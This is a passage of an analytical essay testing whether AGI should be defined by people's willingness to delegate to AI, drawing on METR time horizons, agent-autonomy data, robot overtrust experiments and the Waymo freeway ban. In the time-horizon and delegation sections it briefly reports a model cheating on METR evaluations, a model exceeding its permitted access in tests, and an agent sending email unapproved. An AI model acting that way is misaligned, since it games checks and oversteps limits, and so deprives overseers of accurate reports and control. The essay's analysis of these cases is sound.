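The word "settles" in step 4 is ambiguous. It could mean that trust *makes* a system AGI, much as acceptance makes printed paper into money. A system that nobody was willing to use unsupervised would then not be AGI, however able it was. This reading requires all four steps, and the first two have to be stronger than they look. There must be no level of ability that could settle the matter, not just disagreement about the right level. Unsupervised work must also be part of what "AGI" means, rather than only something people hope to get from it.

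Alternatively, trust could *cause* AGI's effects. A system might be AGI in a laboratory for years, but wages and scientific research would change only after people gave it work. This reading requires steps 2 and 3, taken as claims about where the effects come from. It doesn't require step 1, because it could be true even if everyone agreed on a test for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technologies spread slowly supports it, though they don't think AGI is a useful milestone. Someone who holds the capability view can also accept this reading.

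Or trust could be a *sign* of AGI, as a fever is a sign of infection. Step 1 then gives a practical reason to look for a sign, since there is no agreed test, and steps 2 and 3 explain why that sign would be delegation. But this reading also needs a missing premise, that people mostly delegate to systems that deserve trust. Shipper's essay fits this reading best, because he avoids setting technical criteria for his five components and says that if people leave their agents running, all five must be present to some extent.

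Only the first reading contradicts the capability view, so the objections matter most to people who hold it.

### Disagreement about the line

Step 1 is true, but there can be clear cases even when people dispute where the line falls. Some medical guidelines start high blood pressure at 140 and others at 130, but a patient who measures 200 has it by both, and no doctor would diagnose her by asking whether her family was willing to treat her as ill. It doesn't follow from step 1 that ability is the wrong thing to measure. Burnell and colleagues make a similar complaint, that existing tests cover too little of human cognition and compare systems poorly with people, and conclude that researchers should build better tests.

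Willingness to delegate has no agreed threshold either, so if the lack of one ruled out ability as the standard for AGI, it would rule out trust too. Someone would have to decide how many people must be willing to delegate, for which tasks, and with how much money at stake. Nguyen regards trust as a disposition not to ask questions, and dispositions come in degrees.

A defender of the trust view can reply that delegation solves a problem that tests leave open. A test can show that one system is better at mathematics and another at remembering its clients, but not which ability matters more. An employer choosing between them decides by what the job requires, and millions of such choices might produce a weighting of these abilities that no committee of researchers could agree on. The reply has some force because, as *Unsocial Intelligence* argues, defining AGI is partly a choice about values,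 and it is reasonable to ask who should make it. But the employers are still comparing what the systems can do, so their choices could help set the standard for AGI without being what makes a system meet it.

### Ability and permission

Step 2 fits some definitions of AGI better than others. Under OpenAI's charter, AGI must be "highly autonomous", but Legg and Hutter's formula and the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues do not require anyone to let a system work alone. Morris and colleagues deliberately treat ability and autonomy separately, and their autonomy scale describes how a person and an AI system divide the work.

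| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising a set of documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
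| 3. Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | The AI leads, and the person guides it or does smaller parts | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | A personal assistant that acts by itself | Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence |

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still choose which level to use. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need to take the wheel for their driving tests, and some people will drive for pleasure. Morris and colleagues say that people might build an AGI and decide not to let it act autonomously, or give it different amounts of autonomy in different circumstances. The system would still be AGI on their definition, but not if trust makes a system AGI.

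*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, rates the scheme highly on this point because anyone judging a claim about AGI knows exactly what role autonomy plays. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the related point that developers can design an agent to act more or less independently without changing its abilities or its setting. The same distinction applies to people. An airline pilot whose employer grounds her during a dispute still knows how to fly, even though she no longer has permission.

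The best answer to this objection is that working without supervision is itself an ability, and a supervised test can't fully reveal it. A trainee may do excellent work with her manager in the room and panic when she is alone. Morris and colleagues partly agree, since they expect the three highest levels of autonomy to work well only if a system has certain skills, such as knowing when to ask a person for help. A fully autonomous agent would also have to act as people intend without constant oversight. A good test of AGI should therefore include these skills. But this answer makes AGI depend on whether a system *could* work unsupervised, which is true or false before anyone lets it try.

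Step 2 may also be wrong about what people get when they delegate a great deal. In *After Automation*, Shipper reports that the company Every has automated everything it can and tests new models before their release. Yet it employs almost 30 people and seems to have more human work than ever. For example, it still hires people for customer service, with a lot of help from agents.

### Work that needs no trust

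According to step 3, unsupervised work requires people to grant authority and stop checking. These are separate decisions, and some work can go ahead while people keep checking. Tomašev and colleagues point out that delegation can be "trustless" when results are easy to verify. A mathematician can leave an agent alone with a problem for a week and, without judging how reliable the agent is, accept its proof if a proof-checking program confirms every step.

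People can also check only occasionally, or only when something unusual happens. Ruth could let her agent file returns but have the bank ask her about any payment over $500. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as making a trade or deleting a database, than on actions like drafting an email. Ordinary delegation therefore involves many partial grants of authority, with different checks on each, and there may never be a day when people stop checking.

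A defender of the trust view can point out that checking, like any other work left to people, limits output. If an accountant needs three hours to prepare a return and one hour to check an agent's, the agent can at most triple the number of clients she handles. Some work is much harder to check than a tax return. Tomašev and colleagues say that open-ended research requires either a highly trusted worker or costly oversight, and that for high-stakes tasks the cost of monitoring an AI system could make a human the cheaper choice. If AGI is supposed to transform the economy, the defender can say, people will have to give up most checks.

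She can add that checks also depend on trust. The mathematician who accepts the proof checker's result doesn't inspect the proof checker. Nguyen argues that people have limited time and attention, so they must often stop questioning the things they rely on. This is a good defence of a weaker version of step 3. Large-scale unsupervised work does require people to stop checking somewhere, but they may be trusting a proof checker, an inspector or a law rather than the AI system.

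*The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that public trust in AI should rest on institutions of this kind. It distinguishes this trust from trust in the companies that make or use AI. Personal trust takes effort to build, and a complex society has too many people and products for anyone to build it with all of them, so people depend on rules and penalties, especially legal ones. Similarly, few airline passengers can judge whether an aircraft is safe, but they board because they expect regulators to ground unsafe ones.

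This matters for step 4 because a new law could make people more willing to delegate to AI systems without changing the systems. If a government made developers pay for every error in a tax return, millions of cautious taxpayers might give AI systems their logins within a year. On the causal reading, this is unsurprising because good regulation would bring AGI's effects forward. But if trust makes a system AGI, passing the liability law would have turned existing software into AGI.

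### Warranted and mistaken trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust treats the question of when trust is warranted as central, using "warranted" broadly to include "justified" and "well-grounded". This question is difficult for the trust view whether or not people's trust turns out to be warranted.

If people trust a system because it deserves it, their trust follows from qualities the system already had, such as skill, reliability and staying within its limits. They begin to trust it when they find out about those qualities or act on what they know. But people can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and if trust makes a system AGI, their mistake would make this one AGI too. A company could then create AGI through advertising, and a newspaper could undo it by reporting the system's mistakes, even if the system itself never changed.

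People are likely to trust AI systems too much in some cases and too little in others. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, which makes it hard for people to know how far to trust them. They also note that people can quickly withdraw their trust after an unexpected error. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes adds to the problem, because someone who has stopped thinking about an agent's reliability may be slow to notice that it has got worse.

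One reply is to accept the consequence and say that AGI, like money, depends on acceptance. But a banknote only has to be accepted to do its job, while a tax agent has to get the return right. If everyone trusted a bad agent, its returns would still be wrong.

A better reply borrows from Proudfoot's reading of Turing. An apple is red even in the dark, because it would look red to normal observers in daylight. Likewise, a defender could say that a system is AGI if well-informed people *would* delegate most of their work to it after a long and fair trial, whatever they do now. Under this definition, neither advertising nor a scandal based on a false report could change whether a system is AGI, because people misled by either are not well informed. The definition also explains how a system could be AGI before anyone had used it.

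However, it gives up step 4 as originally stated, because people's actual willingness no longer determines when AGI arrives. It also brings the trust view very close to the capability view. Well-informed people would base their decision on how well the system worked during the trial, so a system would count as AGI mainly because of its abilities and reliability.

An agent's record shows how often it fails, but people would still have to decide how much failure to accept. Ruth might accept an agent that makes a small mistake in one return out of fifty, since the tax office will let her correct it. A hospital pharmacist might refuse an agent that gets one dose in ten thousand wrong.

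## How reliable a system must be before people delegate

Ruth and the pharmacist each have to weigh the harm a mistake could do against the effort of checking, and we can combine the two with simple algebra.

### When to stop checking

Suppose an agent does a job correctly with probability p. A correct job is worth B to the user, and an uncaught mistake costs her L. She can check the work at a cost of c. Assume that a check catches every mistake and that correcting one costs nothing extra.

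If she checks, she always ends up with a correct result, so she gets B − c. If she doesn't, she gains B with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, which averages pB − (1 − p)L. Skipping the check pays when

pB − (1 − p)L > B − c,

which simplifies to

p > 1 − c/(B + L).

A mistake loses the user B + L, because she misses the job's benefit, B, and suffers the damage, L. She should check the work when that loss, multiplied by the chance of a mistake, is more than c, the cost of checking. If B is 100 and c is 20, the required success rate depends on L as follows.

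| Cost of an uncaught mistake (L) | Success rate needed to skip checks | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 1 in 55 |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 505 |

Suppose Ruth's agent gets one return in 50 wrong, and checking a return takes an hour that she values at $50. She should stop checking if B + L is less than $2,500, which is plausible for a mistake that the tax office will let her correct. If the pharmacist's agent gets one dose in 10,000 wrong and a check costs $2, she should keep checking if B + L is more than $20,000. She is right to keep checking, because a wrong dose can kill someone and that loss is far greater than $20,000.

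The required success rate rises when work is easier to check. If c falls from 20 to 2 while L is 100, the rate rises from 90% to 99%, so people may check an agent more often once its developer makes its work easier to check. A check that catches only half the mistakes is worth half as much, which lowers the required rate from 90% to 80%.

The rule leaves out several things that affect real decisions, including liability and habit. L is the loss to the person who decides, so if someone else bears the losses from mistakes, she may stop checking while the mistakes are still doing a lot of harm. Few people calculate anything like this, and many will keep the software's default setting or stop checking because the last 30 results were fine.

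Failures can also be correlated. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers use the same agent, and each return has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 returns will be wrong each year. If they all come from a single misreading of the rules, there might be none for 99 years and 10,000 in the next. The average is the same, but a tax office that can correct 100 returns may not be able to correct 10,000 at once.

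Finally, the user rarely knows p. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99.8% of the time, she would need to see it do about 1,500 jobs without a failure. Ruth files one return a year, so she has to rely on other people's records of the agent's performance.

Errors accumulate over the steps of a job. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a ten-step job without an error about 90% of the time, and a hundred-step job only about 37% of the time. To complete a hundred steps without an error 99.8% of the time, it could make only about one error in 50,000 steps. An agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes can do better than this.

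### Time horizons

The nonprofit METR measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it estimates how long a person takes from the times of those who succeed. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

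An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours measure how long the person takes, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article from September, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. But these numbers probably belong to an older model, because they are close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first figures for that model, which came out in February, were 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours. In October, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* noted that newer frontier models were missing from its table of METR's horizons.

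Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is roughly ten times its 80% horizon. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which in August 2025 had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, a span of six months, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon grew only about two and a half times. However, METR changed its task set in between, and it thinks the two horizons follow very similar trends. The estimates are also imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon.

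Choosing a success rate is partly a judgement about stakes, as the rule for skipping checks shows. In the table above, 80% is enough only if a failure does no damage beyond the lost benefit. Even then, 50% would be enough only if the effort of checking were worth half as much as the job. The pharmacist would want to know the horizon at a 99.99% success rate. A programmer can make good use of an agent that fails half the time if software tests automatically reject its bad code, because checking then takes her almost no effort.

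METR doesn't publish a horizon even for 99% reliability. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. If a fitted curve passes through 50% success at 12 hours and 80% at 70 minutes, extending it gives 90% at about 18 minutes and 99% at about 19 seconds. The 99% figure is unreliable because it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

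Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to doubt that shape. He reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

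The times humans take to complete the tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could make the time horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but would hardly change how fast the horizons double.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can tell these tasks apart can delegate far more than the average suggests. Otherwise, she may waste time rerunning a task that the agent will never complete. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 90% would achieve that more than half the time.

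What counts as success is disputed. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An employer would count them as failures, and perhaps as worse than ordinary ones, because work that only looks finished is harder to catch.

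METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, so they are tidier than most paid work. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that progress continued on tasks a computer can check, but that models were weaker where the work required judgement. Models also designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff found none of them useful.

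### What programmers let an agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people delegate. It analyses millions of interactions with the company's models from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from its coding agent, Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from customers' own agents, where Anthropic could see only individual actions, such as running a program or sending an email.

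By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. People who had used it fewer than 50 times did this in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic thinks that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

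Under the definitions used here, many of the experienced users delegate without fully trusting the agent, because they still watch it. Some of the increase in automatic approval may also be due to which users kept using the agent. Those who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up were very heavy users, and people who disliked or distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it by then.

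The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released better models, so the company suspects that growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly.

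In customers' own agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. The rule for skipping checks suggests an explanation, which Anthropic also offers. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more work, and people may stop doing it even if a mistake would be worse. Only 0.8% of all the actions appeared to be irreversible. People may be keeping such actions for themselves, but the share could also be low because even a job that ends with an irreversible payment consists mostly of harmless steps, like reading files.

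These figures describe one company's customers, and nearly half of the actions their agents took were in software engineering. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data and couldn't read the underlying conversations to check Claude's classifications. It also couldn't see whether a person reviewed an agent's work later. The percentages may have changed since, as models have improved a great deal.

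### What students wanted to approve

Programmers can usually undo a bad change to their code. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) looked at more ordinary tasks, some of which nobody can undo. In the July study, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The agent found a tuition deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule, and checked which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

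All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the email without asking. They didn't object to it writing the email but wanted to approve the email before it went out, and none ruled out using the agent in future. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

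Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning users regret what the agent did without permission, even when it did the job well. They think the students reacted this way because the action was irreversible and visible to someone else, not just because the stakes were high. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the students could verify the answer before acting on it.

The students' preference also makes sense under the rule. Suppose reading an email takes 50 cents' worth of time, a good email is worth $5, and a bad one does $100 worth of damage to a student's reputation. She should read each email before it is sent unless the agent gets more than 99.5% of them right.

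However, the students also rated the agent least successful on the email task, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more on the others, so worse work might explain part of the difference. The students all did the tasks in the same order, and they used a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing them first. The study included only 20 students from one department, so it is weak evidence of how most people would react.

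AI companies now advertise restraint as a reason to delegate. OpenAI says users can hand tasks to GPT-6 Astra "with greater confidence". In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, went beyond the target it had permission to access in 48% of cases, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a perfect score doesn't prove the true rate is zero. A system that oversteps in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of never overstepping in a hundred-case test.

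How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to what they will delegate to it. The students' average trust in the agent on the email task was 3.10, slightly above the middle of the scale, even though they all wanted it to ask first. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey of people in China and the United States, suggests one reason. It used 1,546 responses to identify four components of trust and another 1,426 to confirm them: emotional trust, belief in the system's competence, belief in its good intentions and integrity, and perceived risk. It then sorted people into six groups with different combinations of these. Someone can think that an agent is competent and still consider it risky to use, and a single figure for how many people "trust AI" doesn't show such differences.

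### Whether delegation lags behind ability

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with Claude Code's longest turns, about 42 minutes, but acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. METR's figure is how long the work would take a person, while Claude Code's is how long the agent ran. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would do five hours of human work in about 43 minutes, so these two numbers don't show an overhang. The smooth growth in turn length is better evidence, because it suggests that something other than the model's ability was limiting how long people let it work.

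The benchmarks may also overstate what AI systems can do, in which case users are right to be cautious. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios may be too large because they depend on projections rather than METR's direct measurements. But METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

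Delegation therefore lags behind the headline time horizons, but some of that lag is probably good judgement. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, even when those tasks are well defined. A manager who knows this has no reason to let it work unchecked on a 12-hour job.

There is stronger evidence that delegation depends on the task. Students who let an agent search their files and plan their week still wanted to approve its emails, which a single level of trust in the agent would not explain. Experience also matters, since regular users of Claude Code gave it more freedom and learned when to interrupt it. If delegation determines when AGI arrives, AGI could arrive for programming long before it does for dispensing drugs.

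## Cases where trust and capability come apart

Experienced users of Claude Code gave it more freedom after watching it work, and the models behind it were improving at the same time. When trust and ability rise together like this, it is hard to tell which one AGI depends on. It is easier to tell when people trust a machine that can't do the job, or restrict one that can. Such cases separate the three readings of the trust view: that trust makes a system AGI, that it causes AGI's effects, and that it is a sign of AGI. The real examples include a chatbot, a robot and a fleet of taxis. All are far from AGI, but they show on a small scale how trust and ability are related.

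### Trust without ability

The best-known version of ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched each sentence a user typed for a keyword such as "my", split the sentence there, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock reply. If a user typed "My boyfriend made me come here", it replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it asked the user to go on or returned to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while appearing to know almost nothing about the world.

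Joseph Weizenbaum described people's reactions to his 1966 program ELIZA in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested storing everyone's conversations so he could read them, people accused him of planning to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Some practising psychiatrists believed the program could grow into an almost automatic form of therapy.

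These are anecdotes from a man who was alarmed by the reactions, so they show that people can respond this way but not how often. Like Ruth with her tax agent in the first year, the secretary was at ease with ELIZA, but she gave it no work to do. The psychiatrists were ready to delegate, though to a better program that nobody had written yet. ELIZA is therefore a good objection to defining AGI by how comfortable people feel, but a weaker one to defining it by delegation.

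A 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech came closer to testing delegation, because people had to decide which way to leave a building that seemed to be on fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and his colleagues recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. With some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice. With several others, it stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down.

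Once the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, lit up in red, pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteer had come in through.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly a few minutes before. The researchers also ran smaller tests of other kinds of failure. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. If the other 16 volunteers were all in the smaller tests, 11 of them followed it too. Even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the safe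 route they already knew.

Following the robot to an exit at the back may have seemed sensible, because the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through. Following it toward the dark room is harder to explain. The researchers suspected that the robot had become an "authority figure" to people under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may also be glad to hand over responsibility for the decision.

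People were less forgiving of a robot's poor performance when the danger was only on a screen. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had online participants find their way out of two virtual mazes and choose each time whether to use a robot guide. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed poorly, and people who reported less trust were much less likely to use the robot.

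A later live experiment confirms the 2016 finding that people will follow a robot in an apparent emergency. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, 2023) set off a smoke alarm near unsuspecting people, and about 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment mainly compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, so it doesn't replicate the more surprising finding that people will follow a robot that has just failed.

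*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation that did vary whether the robot had made an earlier mistake. When the robot offered to lead participants all the way to an exit, 75% followed it if it had made no mistake and 60% if it had. When a crowd was running the other way, 45% followed a robot that had made no mistake and under 12% followed one that had. Wagner, who also worked on the 2016 experiment, says that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical robots have had mixed success.

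These numbers weaken the claim that trust is a sign of ability. Trust is evidence of ability only if people trust capable systems more often than incapable ones. In the 2016 experiment, everyone followed the robot whether or not it had performed well, so an observer could learn nothing about its record from seeing someone follow it. In Wagner's virtual evacuation without a crowd, an observer could learn a little. If the observer initially thought a good and a bad record equally likely, learning that one participant had followed the robot would raise the probability of a good record from 50% to about 56% (75 ÷ 135).

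The claim that trust *makes* a system capable is harder to defend. However many people followed such robots, the robots still wouldn't be able to find the way out. That remains true even if, as the claim's defender can say, 26 people in a smoky building are not a society and finding an exit is not most human work. The causal claim, however, fits the experiment well. People went towards the back exit because they followed the robot, and in a real fire that could have saved or killed them.

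### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's driverless taxis seem to be the opposite case, in which a government held back a machine with a good record. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). In the same article, Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that built up the record.

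The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a similar result for an earlier period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. Companies report scrapes that most drivers would not, so the comparison depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes an ordinary person would have reported. They counted 64 for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

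On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The previous week, three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that a driver filmed another Waymo car trying to get past Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions, but it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

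Some people would call this distrust of a proven machine. In July, Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety offices, had complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths human drivers cause, according to the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*. He wanted regulators to judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than by a single incident or viral video.

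But data from millions of miles can hide a gap in ability. Suppose that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, except on the one mile in 10,000 that passes a construction closure, where they had ten times as many. Their overall reduction would still be 81.9%. Waymo's company-wide data are also weak evidence about freeway driving, because the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025 and suspended them for part of 2026.

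KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, and that the department acted in November because they had done it again after restrictions and corrective measures. The department had therefore identified a specific part of driving, recognising closed lanes, that the cars couldn't do reliably. The rule for skipping checks also explains why the department didn't leave the decision to passengers. The people most at risk were construction workers, who hadn't chosen to ride in a Waymo. And because the cars share software, one may repeat another's mistake, as three did at the same closure.

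California's order was therefore mostly a sound response to a gap in ability. It was narrow, since Waymo could keep giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, and it will end when the company shows that it has fixed the problem. A reasonable person could still oppose the order, because if Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on freeways too, passengers who switch to human drivers could suffer more injuries than the order prevents. We would need separate crash figures for freeways to know.

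On the capability view, the order did not change what the cars could do, just as grounding a pilot doesn't take away her skill. The causal claim is again correct, since the benefits and dangers of driverless freeway travel stopped when the rides did. The department's decision was also a better sign of ability than anything in the evacuation experiment, because officials had looked at repeated failures and had time to think. Reimer argues that companies could help passengers make similarly informed judgments by admitting the cars' limits, including the need for remote staff when the cars run into trouble.

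Trust in these cars varied within society. Many passengers were presumably happy to take the freeway, but the regulator wouldn't let them. Anyone who says AGI arrives when society trusts AI systems has to say whose trust counts when customers and regulators disagree.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs allow what Tomašev and colleagues call "trustless" delegation, because a program can check them. A proof checker such as Lean has a small core program that accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and the steps already accepted. The same rules apply whether a famous professor or an unknown model wrote the proof. If a model wrote one valid proof in every thousand attempts, the checker could reject the other 999, and the failures would waste only computing time.

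OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations went through a check of this kind. People still had to read the statement it proved, because a checker can confirm a theorem but can't detect that a reader has confused it with another. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) explains that the proof shows a fluid reaching infinite speed under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used a heavily AI-assisted proof to answer the separate question of whether a fluid could do this with no force acting on it. The mathematician Terence Tao discusses their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

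On the capability view, these proofs are strong evidence of mathematical ability. Someone who thinks that trust makes a system AGI can't count them as evidence of AGI at all, because mathematicians could accept them without trusting the model. The proofs also narrow the claim that trust *causes* AGI's effects. AI has already changed mathematics without that trust, so the claim applies only to work that is hard to check. Most work is still hard to check, because no program can confirm that an email to a professor is tactful or that a business plan is wise.

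### Ability without candour

When nobody can easily check an answer, it matters a great deal whether a system declines to answer instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share on which it guessed. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

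To see what these rates mean for delegation, suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions, but one guesses on 59% of the remaining 400 and the other on 4%.

| | Guesses on 59% | Guesses on 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 16 |
| Declined to answer | 164 | 384 |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 71.8% | 97.4% |

A test that counts only correct answers would give the two models the same score. But if a user needs at least 90% of answers to be right before she stops checking, she can rely only on the model that rarely guesses.

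The guessing rate can also mislead because it doesn't measure how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 900 of the 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives 59 wrong answers, while one that answers only 300 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives 77. A model with web search may also look up facts it would otherwise guess.

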